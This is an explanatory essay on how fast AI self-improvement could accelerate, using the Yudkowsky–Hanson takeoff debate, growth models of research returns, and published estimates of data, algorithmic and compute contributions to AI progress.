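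This is a very clear case of a few insights mattering more than many small ones, as Yudkowsky argued. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. But a team with little hardware would have gained much less from even a brilliant design. MIT FutureTech's summary of the work, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, suggests that growth in computing power may be behind much of what looks like progress in algorithms. A valuable idea may also look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test, so finding the next one could require a great deal of computing power. And even an insight that accounts for most of a decade's progress may not leave its inventors ahead. Google's researchers published the Transformer, so every competitor could use it.

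All of this depends on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. A small error in the estimate of how quickly LSTMs improve with scale would change the factor of 352 considerably, and researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than tuning Transformers. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues cover only changes up to 2023, which leaves out most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They did not experiment with different collections of text, so they could not measure the contribution of better text.

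Better text may have contributed a great deal to AI progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters credit algorithms with all the progress that computing power does not explain, although much of it comes from data. He compares Llama 2 and Qwen3, two open models whose architecture and training setup he says are practically identical. Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to its larger and better-chosen training data. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge numbers of artificial problems in mathematics and programming, which resemble the tests developers use to judge models.

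Millidge compares the difference to that between a child who wanders in from the jungle to take an exam and a child whose parents have prepared them for it since birth. Both may have the same natural ability, but the prepared child will do far better. He suspects that Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests that knowledge. If he is right, language models are weaker evidence against Hanson's joke about betterness than they first appear. Some of their skills improved together because companies collected material for each at the same time.

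Millidge also points to spending on data, estimating that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it to AI laboratories, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Laboratories pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and show their reasoning. Millidge calls this a large-scale repeat of the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote experts' knowledge into rules. The approach resembles Lenat's, except that today's experts supply examples and the network learns the rules from them.

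Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence and that his argument is "theoretically just vibes". He counts reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers as a real advance in algorithms, though it also depends on data. He proposes testing his claim by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same amount of computation, to see where the gains come from.

A year later, Patel and Han did something close to this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, most of them multiple choice. At their largest scale, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while moving from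 the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of only 3.7.

The gains overlapped here as well. 12 times 3.7 is about 44, but using both the newest recipe and the newest text saved only a factor of about 15. (Patel and Han report a combined gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years.) The separate factors for recipes and text therefore don't split progress neatly between the two.

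These results seem to contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues, but they answer a different question.

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2023 | 2019–2025 |
| Oldest design | LSTM | GPT-2, already a Transformer |
| Measure of performance | Accuracy in predicting text | Scores on ten sets of questions |
| Compared different texts | No | Yes |
| Largest gain | The switch to Transformers | Better text |

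Patel and Han start after the switch to Transformers, so their method could not detect the effect of that switch. They also chose the best balance between model size and amount of text for every combination, so their results exclude the other large change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Where the two sets of experiments overlap, they agree fairly well. Published improvements to the Transformer since its invention have brought only modest savings, at least in small models.

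Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on design hardly mattered after 2019. Many design changes made larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable and using memory better, rather than saving computation. Careful selection of text may also help small models more than large ones, because small models have less capacity to spare for low-quality text. The relative importance of data and design could therefore be quite different in the largest models. The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older text, probably because the test questions had little to do with such material.

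Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says "algorithmic progress" is probably "a bit of a misnomer", since the term covers better data as well as better algorithms. Grouping them together obscures what Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about, which was whether ability comes from design or from accumulated knowledge. The measurements so far suggest that one change of architecture made an exceptional difference, and that many improvements in data and engineering have added to it since. That history is lumpier than Hanson expected, but a single team made only part of the progress.

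### When AI makes its own data

Hanson's argument from content assumes that an AI project must get most of its content from the outside world. AlphaGo Zero did not have to, and language models now produce part of their own training material too. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model tries many solutions to a mathematical or programming problem, a computer tests them, and the model learns from those that work. A better-designed model finds more good solutions, and training on them makes it better still. In such fields, a project can use computing power to produce its own content.

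The process still needs problems to work on and a way of checking the answers. Millidge described companies building copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb so that models could practise using them, along with large collections of recordings of people doing the same tasks. He took this effort as a sign that AI still lacked something central to learning, and it made him expect human-level AI somewhat later. He thought AI was unlikely to reach superintelligence suddenly if people had to prepare every task this way.

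That conclusion depends on people continuing to do the preparation. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that much of the past improvement in data came from the kind of work automated researchers could do by trial and error. They could filter a collection of text in many ways, train a small model on each version, and keep whatever worked best. No single step would need a deep insight. Progress could then consist of many small discoveries, as Hanson argues, and one project might still make them very quickly, as Yudkowsky argues.

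The supply of good training data may still set a limit. Patel and Han note that most of the datasets they tested are different selections from the same web pages, and that people can improve a fixed stock only so far. They did not test whether synthetic text can extend that stock. Cunningham and colleagues list data among the possible bottlenecks to self-improvement, but also cite Ho and colleagues, who argue that most progress in algorithms lets a model learn more from the same data. Another difficulty arises if the best new designs show their value only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore asks whether progress in algorithms could still produce a rapid takeoff if total computing power stayed constant.

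If AI can make and test its own data, the distinction between design and knowledge matters less than how long it takes to check new knowledge. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language or run a program's tests in seconds or minutes. A new way of training large models may take weeks to test, and a new drug takes years. An AI that produced its own data could therefore improve very quickly at mathematics and programming but would still have to wait for results in most other fields. How much this would speed up AI research depends on how much of that research a computer can check quickly.

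## When does self-improvement speed up?

How quickly an AI can test its ideas determines how long one round of self-improvement takes. Yudkowsky expected later rounds to be much shorter or much longer than the first. In posts from December 2008 that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he argued that natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace, and that human brains had then improved technology at a roughly exponential pace. He thought that if an AI used its intelligence to improve that same intelligence, its progress would either stop or accelerate out of control. A smooth takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

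If his argument is right, an AI that improves itself from very limited ability to the level of a very clever person should not get stuck there. And programmers should not be able to take an AI that hardly modifies itself and push it smoothly past the cleverest people without setting off an intelligence explosion. He allowed that they might push one smoothly up to average human ability, but said this would count somewhat against his argument.

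Hanson compared the argument to a bad business plan. A company wants a million dollars and has studied many models of demand for its product. In about half of them, demand grows slowly and the investors lose their money. In the rest, it grows quickly and they make billions, so even a 0.1 per cent chance of fast growth seems worth the investment. But very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Hanson also gave an example of a feedback loop in ordinary growth. Cheaper transport lets people trade over longer distances, trade lets them specialise, and some specialists improve transport.

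Yudkowsky answered that a few companies, such as Microsoft and Google, do grow like that. He also thought that much of what slows human economies, such as poor incentives and regulation, would not apply inside a single mind. Hanson's comparison is a good reason to start out doubtful about any particular explosion, but it does not help us tell which loops run away. For that we need some measure of how strong a loop is.

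### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's clearest example of a strong loop begins with a weak one, in which Intel's engineers in 2008 used computers to design better computers. Suppose someone had given them sealed machines from 2018, about a hundred times as fast if speeds kept doubling every 18 months. Yudkowsky guessed that the next doubling would have taken perhaps 17 months instead of 18, because computing power was not what limited the engineers' work.

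Economists measure this kind of influence as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent. Yudkowsky's guess implies an elasticity of about 0.01, so making computers 1 per cent faster would speed up Intel's research by about a hundredth of 1 per cent. Hanson had complained that he could not tell where Yudkowsky drew the line between a "tremendous" influence and a "fractional" one, and an elasticity expresses the size of the influence as a number.

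Now suppose the engineers are brain emulations running on the chips they design, and that their robots, factories and customers speed up with them. Yudkowsky said this was "not the tiniest bit realistic", but it makes the loop easy to follow. The first doubling of speed takes 18 months. The engineers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, and the one after that takes four and a half. The elasticity is now 1, and if the intervals keep halving indefinitely, they add up to 36 months.

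Yudkowsky also wrote this as an equation. Let y be the time the engineers have experienced and t be calendar time. If chip speed grows exponentially with y, then in suitable units dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity at date C. With a doubling time of 18 months, this happens after about 26 months instead of 36, because in the equation the engineers benefit from each small gain immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling.

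The same calculation applies to setbacks. If the engineers were running at 64 times human speed and needed ten years of their own time to get past an obstacle, the rest of the world would see a delay of about eight weeks.

The explosion depends on the assumption that chip speed grows exponentially with research time. If speed grew only with the square root of research time, it would rise linearly once the engineers ran on their own chips. If it grew in proportion to research time, it would rise exponentially, as in ordinary exponential growth. Running the engineers on their own chips speeds up progress in both cases, but progress neither fizzles nor explodes.

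Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said that it left out what even the simplest growth models include. In particular, it leaves out the tendency of research to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, and the fact that doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles what they find.

### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones included both effects in a model of innovation in 1995, and several recent studies of AI progress start from it. Its central equation is

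dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers achieve twice as much. If it is 0.8, they achieve about 1.74 times as much, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
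- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers keeps efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is 0.5, every doubling of efficiency reduces that rate by about 29 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about λ without naming it. Yudkowsky insisted that having a hundred times as many researchers is worth much less than having the original researchers work a hundred times as fast, just as nine women cannot have a baby in one month. If λ is 0.8, a hundred times as many researchers do about 40 times as much work. Researchers working a hundred times as fast would do a hundred times as much, provided that their experiments sped up too. Hanson preferred to start with a single total for labour, but accepted that a model could treat speed separately.

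To turn this into a model of self-improvement, suppose that AIs do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the available computing power, C, times the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so L = C·A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If computing power is constant, only A changes, so the growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Every improvement adds research labour but also makes the next improvement harder, and growth speeds up only if the extra labour more than makes up for the extra difficulty.

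Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the "returns to research" in Davidson and Houlden's model. Growth speeds up if r is above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines r the same way. If r is 1.6, doubling research effort doubles software efficiency 1.6 times, and the better software supplies more than enough effort for the next doubling. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions equal 1 at the threshold but generally differ elsewhere, so Ord's values are not comparable with those in the other papers.

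In this example, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and λ is 0.8. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| | β = 1.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r = λ/β | 0.73 | 1.6 |
| Ord's r = 1 + λ − β | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| Second doubling | 14.8 months | 9.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 1.8 months |
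| First ten doublings together | about 30 years | about 56 months |

With β at 0.5, any number of doublings in software efficiency would fit within about 64 months. This is an explosion in the mathematical sense, but for most of that time growth would be too slow to call a foom. A doubling would still take more than a week until the software was about half a million times as efficient as at the start.

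The model also limits how sharply growth can speed up. Since λ is at most 1 and β is above 0, no doubling can take less than half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the whole series takes at least two years, however strong the loop. Yudkowsky's chip designers are the extreme case, with λ at 1 and β at 0.

However, the first doubling might take much less than a year. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AIs match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people. If research labour rose a thousandfold overnight and λ stayed at 0.8, research would go about 250 times as fast, and a doubling that would have taken 12 months would take a day and a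 half. With β at 0.5, all the doublings would fit within about eight days. With β at 1.1, where growth slows from the start, the first ten doublings would still take only about six weeks.

In that example, the initial jump in labour matters more than whether r is above 1. The very fast takeoff Yudkowsky describes could therefore happen even if research has steeply diminishing returns, but only if automation arrived all at once. Christiano expects it to spread over years, with much of the gain coming before AIs can do everything. λ would also be unlikely to stay at 0.8 if a laboratory went from thousands of researchers to millions, all sharing the same computers for their experiments.

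### Loops with several links

Cunningham and colleagues generalise the threshold using elasticities. In the standard model, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency directly changes the rate of improvement by 1 − β per cent, because the remaining ideas are harder or easier to find, and raises it by another λ per cent through the extra AI labour. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the rate rises by 1.3 per cent in total. Growth speeds up whenever this total is more than 1 per cent.

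A real loop has more links. Better algorithms make a model more capable, which helps researchers find better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 1 per cent better algorithms make a model 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability speeds up research by 0.6 per cent. The loop then adds only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the total. One weak link can therefore hold back a loop whose other links are strong, as with Intel.

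Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that these elasticities are constant. AIs might take over everything except judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and progress would then depend on how fast people could judge them. A shortage of data or of computing power for experiments could also limit progress. In any of these cases, progress might speed up for a while and then slow down again, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. So even if the total is above 1 today, it may not stay there.

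### Why the length of a round matters

The standard model treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain in efficiency went straight back into research. Ord objects that real improvement comes in rounds. He compares it to the howl of a microphone placed near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI development, each round can last months or years. Ord calls the calendar time each round takes the "generation time".

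Suppose a system's gain is always the square of its present ability, which starts at 1. If it improves continuously, dA/dt = A², and ability goes to infinity after one unit of time. If it improves in rounds that each take one unit of time, ability is only 2 after the first round, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth, about 3.3 million. This growth is extremely fast, but ability is finite at every date.

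The same is true of any loop whose rounds have a fixed length. Only a finite number of rounds can finish before a given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can outpace every exponential, but it can't have what mathematicians call a vertical asymptote, a date before which ability passes every finite level. Ord proves that a loop made of separate rounds has such an asymptote only if it meets two conditions:

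1. The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. Ability eventually passes every limit. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

Rounds of self-improvement can keep getting shorter while their total length still grows without limit. If the nth round lasts 12/n months, so that the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, a hundred rounds take about five years and a million take about fourteen, with no date by which all the rounds are finished. If each round instead lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds take only twice as long as the first.

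The second condition is surprisingly weak, because the gains can even shrink as long as their sum has no limit. Ord concludes that an asymptote depends almost entirely on rounds getting shorter, and that bigger gains cannot make up for rounds that stay long.

His example is the timetable Yudkowsky offered in 1996, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then half a year. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had described it in 1985. The timetable meets the first condition because faster computers shorten the rounds.

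The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed does not have to double each time for the total time to stay finite. It is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first. If it is only n times as fast, the rounds shrink in the 12, 6, 4, 3 pattern and the total grows without limit.

Even continuous growth can outpace every exponential without reaching an asymptote. If ability A grows at a rate of A times its natural logarithm, it rises from 10 to about 520 after one unit of time and about 24 million after two, but never becomes infinite at any finite time. Ord thinks this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one gains slightly from having more colleagues. Such cases are rare when improvement is continuous, but he expects them by default when it comes in rounds.

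No one Ord knows of thinks that AI will become infinitely capable. The asymptote matters because it marks where a model must stop being accurate. Ord thinks the rounds will probably stop getting shorter before ability reaches its limit. On his account, growth is first exponential at the speed of human research, then speeds up as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until it levels off. That middle period could still be dangerous. If AI only made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, the world would face ten years of progress every year.

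His model also has a gap that favours Yudkowsky. The standard equation measures efficiency, so it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. A project could also use that labour to make its AIs more intelligent, and Ord notes that nobody has properly modelled this. He treats the efficiency model as a rough lower bound.

### What a takeoff in days would need

An AI that doubled its ability in each round would need ten rounds to become a thousand times more capable, so doing this in a week would allow about 17 hours per round. If each round improved it by 10 per cent, it would need 73 rounds, at a little over two hours each. Each round has to include thinking of a change, making it, testing it, and putting the improved version to work on the next one.

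Different kinds of improvement take very different amounts of time.

| Improvement | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| A successor to today's chip-printing machines | Decades |
| Better training of a new model from scratch | Months |
| Changes to a model's tools, or to the program that manages its work | Seconds, at the quickest |

These are Ord's estimates. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. If takeoff depended on training new models, a week would be too short for even one such run. At three months each, ten runs in a row would take two and a half years, so a company would have to shorten each run by a factor of about 130 to fit all ten into a week.

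Better algorithms could do part of this. If a training method becomes ten times as efficient, a company can train a model in about nine days instead of three months, or use the full three months to train a better one. It has to divide the gain between a shorter run and a better model, but a fast takeoff needs both. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that ingenuity can't reduce.

Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could also get around the problem by improving the same model after its main training. For example, they could fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen tasks. Giving it new tools and better instructions is quicker still. But Ord doubts that the fastest loops can go far by themselves. If an agent keeps rewriting the program that organises its work while the model inside stays the same, it will probably soon run out of useful changes. Chan and colleagues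 also say it is unclear how far these workarounds can go.

Yudkowsky's best reply begins with a distinction he made in "Sustained Strong Recursion", the post about the chip designers. He thought that analyses of faster or more numerous minds leave out better-designed minds, the most interesting part of the problem. If a better design can make as much difference as it did between chimpanzees and humans, a takeoff may not need dozens of rounds of self-improvement. A single three-month training run could produce a model far more capable than its predecessor, and the world would see the change on the day the company switched it on.

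That model might then find improvements to its own code or training that people had missed, leaving the slow ones until last. It could also spread to more computers without any training.

This reply avoids the limit on rounds, but a takeoff of one or two enormous steps gets most of its speed from the size of each step rather than from feedback. It needs a threshold in the design of minds like the one Yudkowsky saw between chimpanzees and humans. Without such a threshold, the AI has to make many smaller improvements, and how quickly it can make them depends on how much it can achieve without training a successor.

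### When research gets harder

A loop can also stop speeding up because the remaining improvements become too difficult. Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines this problem with the delay between rounds. He defines a number that works like the k in Fermi's reactor:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI ability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that remains after losses from ideas that fail their tests, wait for a person to review them, or never get into the next model. σ (sigma) is how quickly research becomes less productive as ability rises. If a is 6, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 1.5 and each gain leads to a larger one. If σ is 4 instead, R falls to 0.75 and the gains die away.

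R does not depend on how many people or computers are already at work. In Burtsev's basic model, more money speeds up progress but does not move it across the threshold. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of self-amplification, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may look no different from ordinary progress.

The delay then limits the speed, because a small gain can be multiplied by R at most about once per delay, however much research a company does. If R is 2 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, the extra progress it causes can double every six months at best. To double it every day, the company would have to cut the delay to a day or make R astronomically large.

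To illustrate, Burtsev simulated progress towards a fixed limit, with a six-month delay. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the limit and artificial superintelligence (ASI) four-fifths of the way there. He varied only the strength of the feedback, a.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
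| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When a is 0.5, the loop never passes the threshold, but feedback still makes ASI arrive about 22 years earlier. When a is 3, R rises slightly above 1 for a while and falls below it again well before AGI, so any explosion is small and ends early. Even so, the gap between AGI and ASI shrinks from 72 years to less than 12.

In the fastest case, the system goes from AGI to ASI in slightly less time than the delay between an improvement and the better research it leads to. The delay limits how fast gains can keep compounding, but improvements made before AGI are still feeding into research after it, and if they are large enough, they can take the system to ASI within a single round. This supports Yudkowsky's reply about large steps, although it happens in the model only when feedback is very strong.

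Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured a, χ or σ. He also built in the slowdown near the end by assuming a fixed limit not far above ASI, which guarantees that research eventually gets too hard. He accepts that a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another burst.

Burtsev also shows that several organisations together can pass the threshold when none could alone. Suppose each gain at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 of a gain at the other, through published research or shared tools. Neither laboratory's self-improvement would sustain itself alone, but across the two, each gain leads to 1.1 further gains. In an explosion of this kind, the industry as a whole would speed up, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to one project leaving everyone behind.

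### Does the soft-takeoff keyhole exist?

Yudkowsky was right that a loop with no outside input will grow exponentially forever only if its returns are exactly balanced. In the standard model, this means r must equal 1, which economists call a knife-edge case. He was also right that small differences near the threshold lead to very different futures. Ord agrees, and adds that measurements of AI ability are so rough that we may not be able to tell which side of the threshold a loop is on.

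But a soft takeoff only has to take years or decades, so growth can slowly speed up or slow down rather than stay exactly exponential. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.8 and a first doubling that takes a year, the first ten doublings take between 3 and 30 years across a wide range of β, from about 0.23 to 1.1.

Growth below the threshold does not have to stop, either. It slows if computing power is constant, but companies keep buying more. If β is 1.1 and computing power doubles every year, software efficiency settles into doubling every four and a half months. Growth settles at some steady rate for any β above λ, without needing a special law of returns. This steady growth lasts only as long as computing power keeps growing, but that could be long enough for a soft takeoff.

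Yudkowsky's argument from history is weaker than the mathematics. It relies on the shapes of past growth curves, which depend on the scale used to measure growth. Ord's example is chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. The ratings are logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so we cannot say which curve Yudkowsky should have folded in on itself.

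He also argued that an AI's processes have no natural connection to a human working week, so it would be a strange coincidence if its progress took a few years rather than seconds or millennia. This argument made more sense for a program that edits its own source code than it does for present-day AI. Training runs last months because companies choose to fill months with as much computation as they can afford, and new chip factories take years to build. As long as important improvements require these steps, it would not be a coincidence for a takeoff to last years.

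The loop may still not keep to its present pace. If AI no longer has to train a successor for each important improvement, or if a single successor turns out to be far better than the last model, improvement could soon become much faster than the human timescale. If neither happens, even a loop well above the threshold would take years rather than days.

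## How strong is the feedback loop today?

Economists and AI researchers have tried to measure the return curves that Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down. Most estimate r, the returns to research, which must be above 1 for fully automated research to speed up by itself.

No AI does all the research yet, so these estimates of r are based on the work of human researchers. Applying them to AIs means assuming that discoveries will get harder to find at the same rate for AIs as for humans.

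### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that computer hardware, farming and drug development all needed ever more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-examines the Bloom team's figures for the whole US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year, but productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by only 1.41 per cent. Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32, which means that doubling research effort raises productivity by a quarter, and doubling productivity takes nearly nine times as much research.

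This fits Hanson's complaint that Yudkowsky's model left out the growing difficulty of research. But Erdil and colleagues found the evidence surprisingly weak. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that the effect of extra researchers is very hard to separate from that of harder problems. 67 years of data provide about as much information for separating the two effects as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that extra researchers had made no difference. Hardly anyone believes that, but it means an r of 0.32 depends on a prior belief that research drives productivity.

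Computer chess provides better data. Between 2013 and 2024, the developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, recorded how much stronger each version was and how many tests they ran each day. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests as a measure of research effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, well above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. However, this shortcut works only if both grew at a steady rate. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The best estimate is therefore that the feedback loop dies away, although 1 is only slightly more than one standard error higher.

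The same data can thus suggest that progress will accelerate or that it will die out, depending on the method. Later writers have not always used the more cautious figure. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, takes 1.25 as typical of Erdil and colleagues' results for software and cites computer chess as an example.

### Estimates for AI research

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It measures effort by the number of papers published in each field and results by how quickly training became more efficient. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues report 90 per cent intervals of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields.

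This is the best numerical support for Yudkowsky's side, but counting papers is a poor way to measure effort. Language models use residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a network, and that idea owes a lot to work on computer vision. A count of papers about language leaves that work out. It also captures little of the work done by people who train models inside companies and publish nothing.

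Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold. They guessed that two-thirds of research money goes on computing. On that basis, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which makes r about 0.96. This measure is also incomplete, because OpenAI benefits from research by people it does not employ.

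| What researchers measured | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | 0.32 |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 0.83 |
| Three fields of AI, by number of papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Language models, by OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 |

Software seems to have better returns than the economy as a whole, which counts against using Bloom and colleagues' results to dismiss an explosion. But for language models, the most relevant case, r is well above the threshold by one measure of effort and just below it by the other.

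Chan and colleagues worked out what the higher estimates would mean, using the averages for the three fields, a λ of 1.40 for parallel work and a β of 1.01 for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

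This is much slower than Yudkowsky's foom for the first year and a half. Under the same equation, all later doublings together would then take about seven weeks. The equation is least believable at this stage, because economists have tested it on growth of a few per cent a year and it allows unlimited progress in a finite time.

The estimate of λ is also doubtful. If λ is 1.40, twice as many researchers do 2.6 times as much work, but they should do less than twice as much because they duplicate some of each other's efforts. Either the estimates are too uncertain to take literally, or the counts of papers miss some of the growth in research effort, in which case r is also too high. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

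Software could improve quickly in the short run even if r is below 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) considers a scenario in which AI has just taken over all software research and the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. The paper very roughly estimates that the most advanced AI now improves about 64-fold a year from hardware and software combined, so a slowing loop could still match much of the present pace for a while. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Only this second case resembles a foom, and 3 is close to the top of even the most favourable interval for r.

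All these estimates also treat better software mainly as a way to get more AI labour from the same chips. Chan and colleagues point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability could matter more than the estimates suggest, as Yudkowsky argued. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately. Greater efficiency lets a given amount of computing power do more research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. That share matters because the tasks depend on one another. Eth and Davidson note that once AI does 95 per cent of the tasks, people can put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5 per cent. After that, speeding up the automated tasks helps very little until AI can take over more of the rest.

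### Can researchers make up for scarce computing power?

An AI company could soon have far more AI researchers than its computers can run experiments for. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In tests of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks with an eight-hour limit. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million full-time researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. These researchers would all have to share the same computers to test their ideas.

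In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. Good researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, but eventually someone has to test whether an idea works in a large model.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much companies change their mix of two inputs when relative prices change. Suppose researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more computing power per researcher. The elasticity is then 2, and the two inputs are good replacements for each other. If the elasticity is below 1, they are poor replacements, and a shortage of either holds up the work.

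With a fixed supply of chips, the usual condition on r applies if the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the chips cap research effort, however many AIs a company runs. Progress could then explode only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. In their first analysis, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power was 2.58, which means that one could easily replace the other. In the second it was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but not statistically distinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

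The two analyses reach different conclusions because they define an experiment differently. The first counts only computing power. The price of computing fell steeply relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose, as happens when a cheap input can replace an expensive one. The second counts experiments close in size to the largest models at the time. Those models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than pay, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still devoted a larger share of their spending to experiments, which suggests that the companies could not do without them.

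Which definition is right depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But that gain comes only once, and if experiments still have to grow in step with the largest models, chips remain the limit. In a summary of their paper, Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, and should keep doing so. Whitfill and Wu's second analysis largely rules out this way around the limit, because the same algorithms also make the largest models more powerful for the same amount of computing power, so experiments have to keep up with more powerful models.

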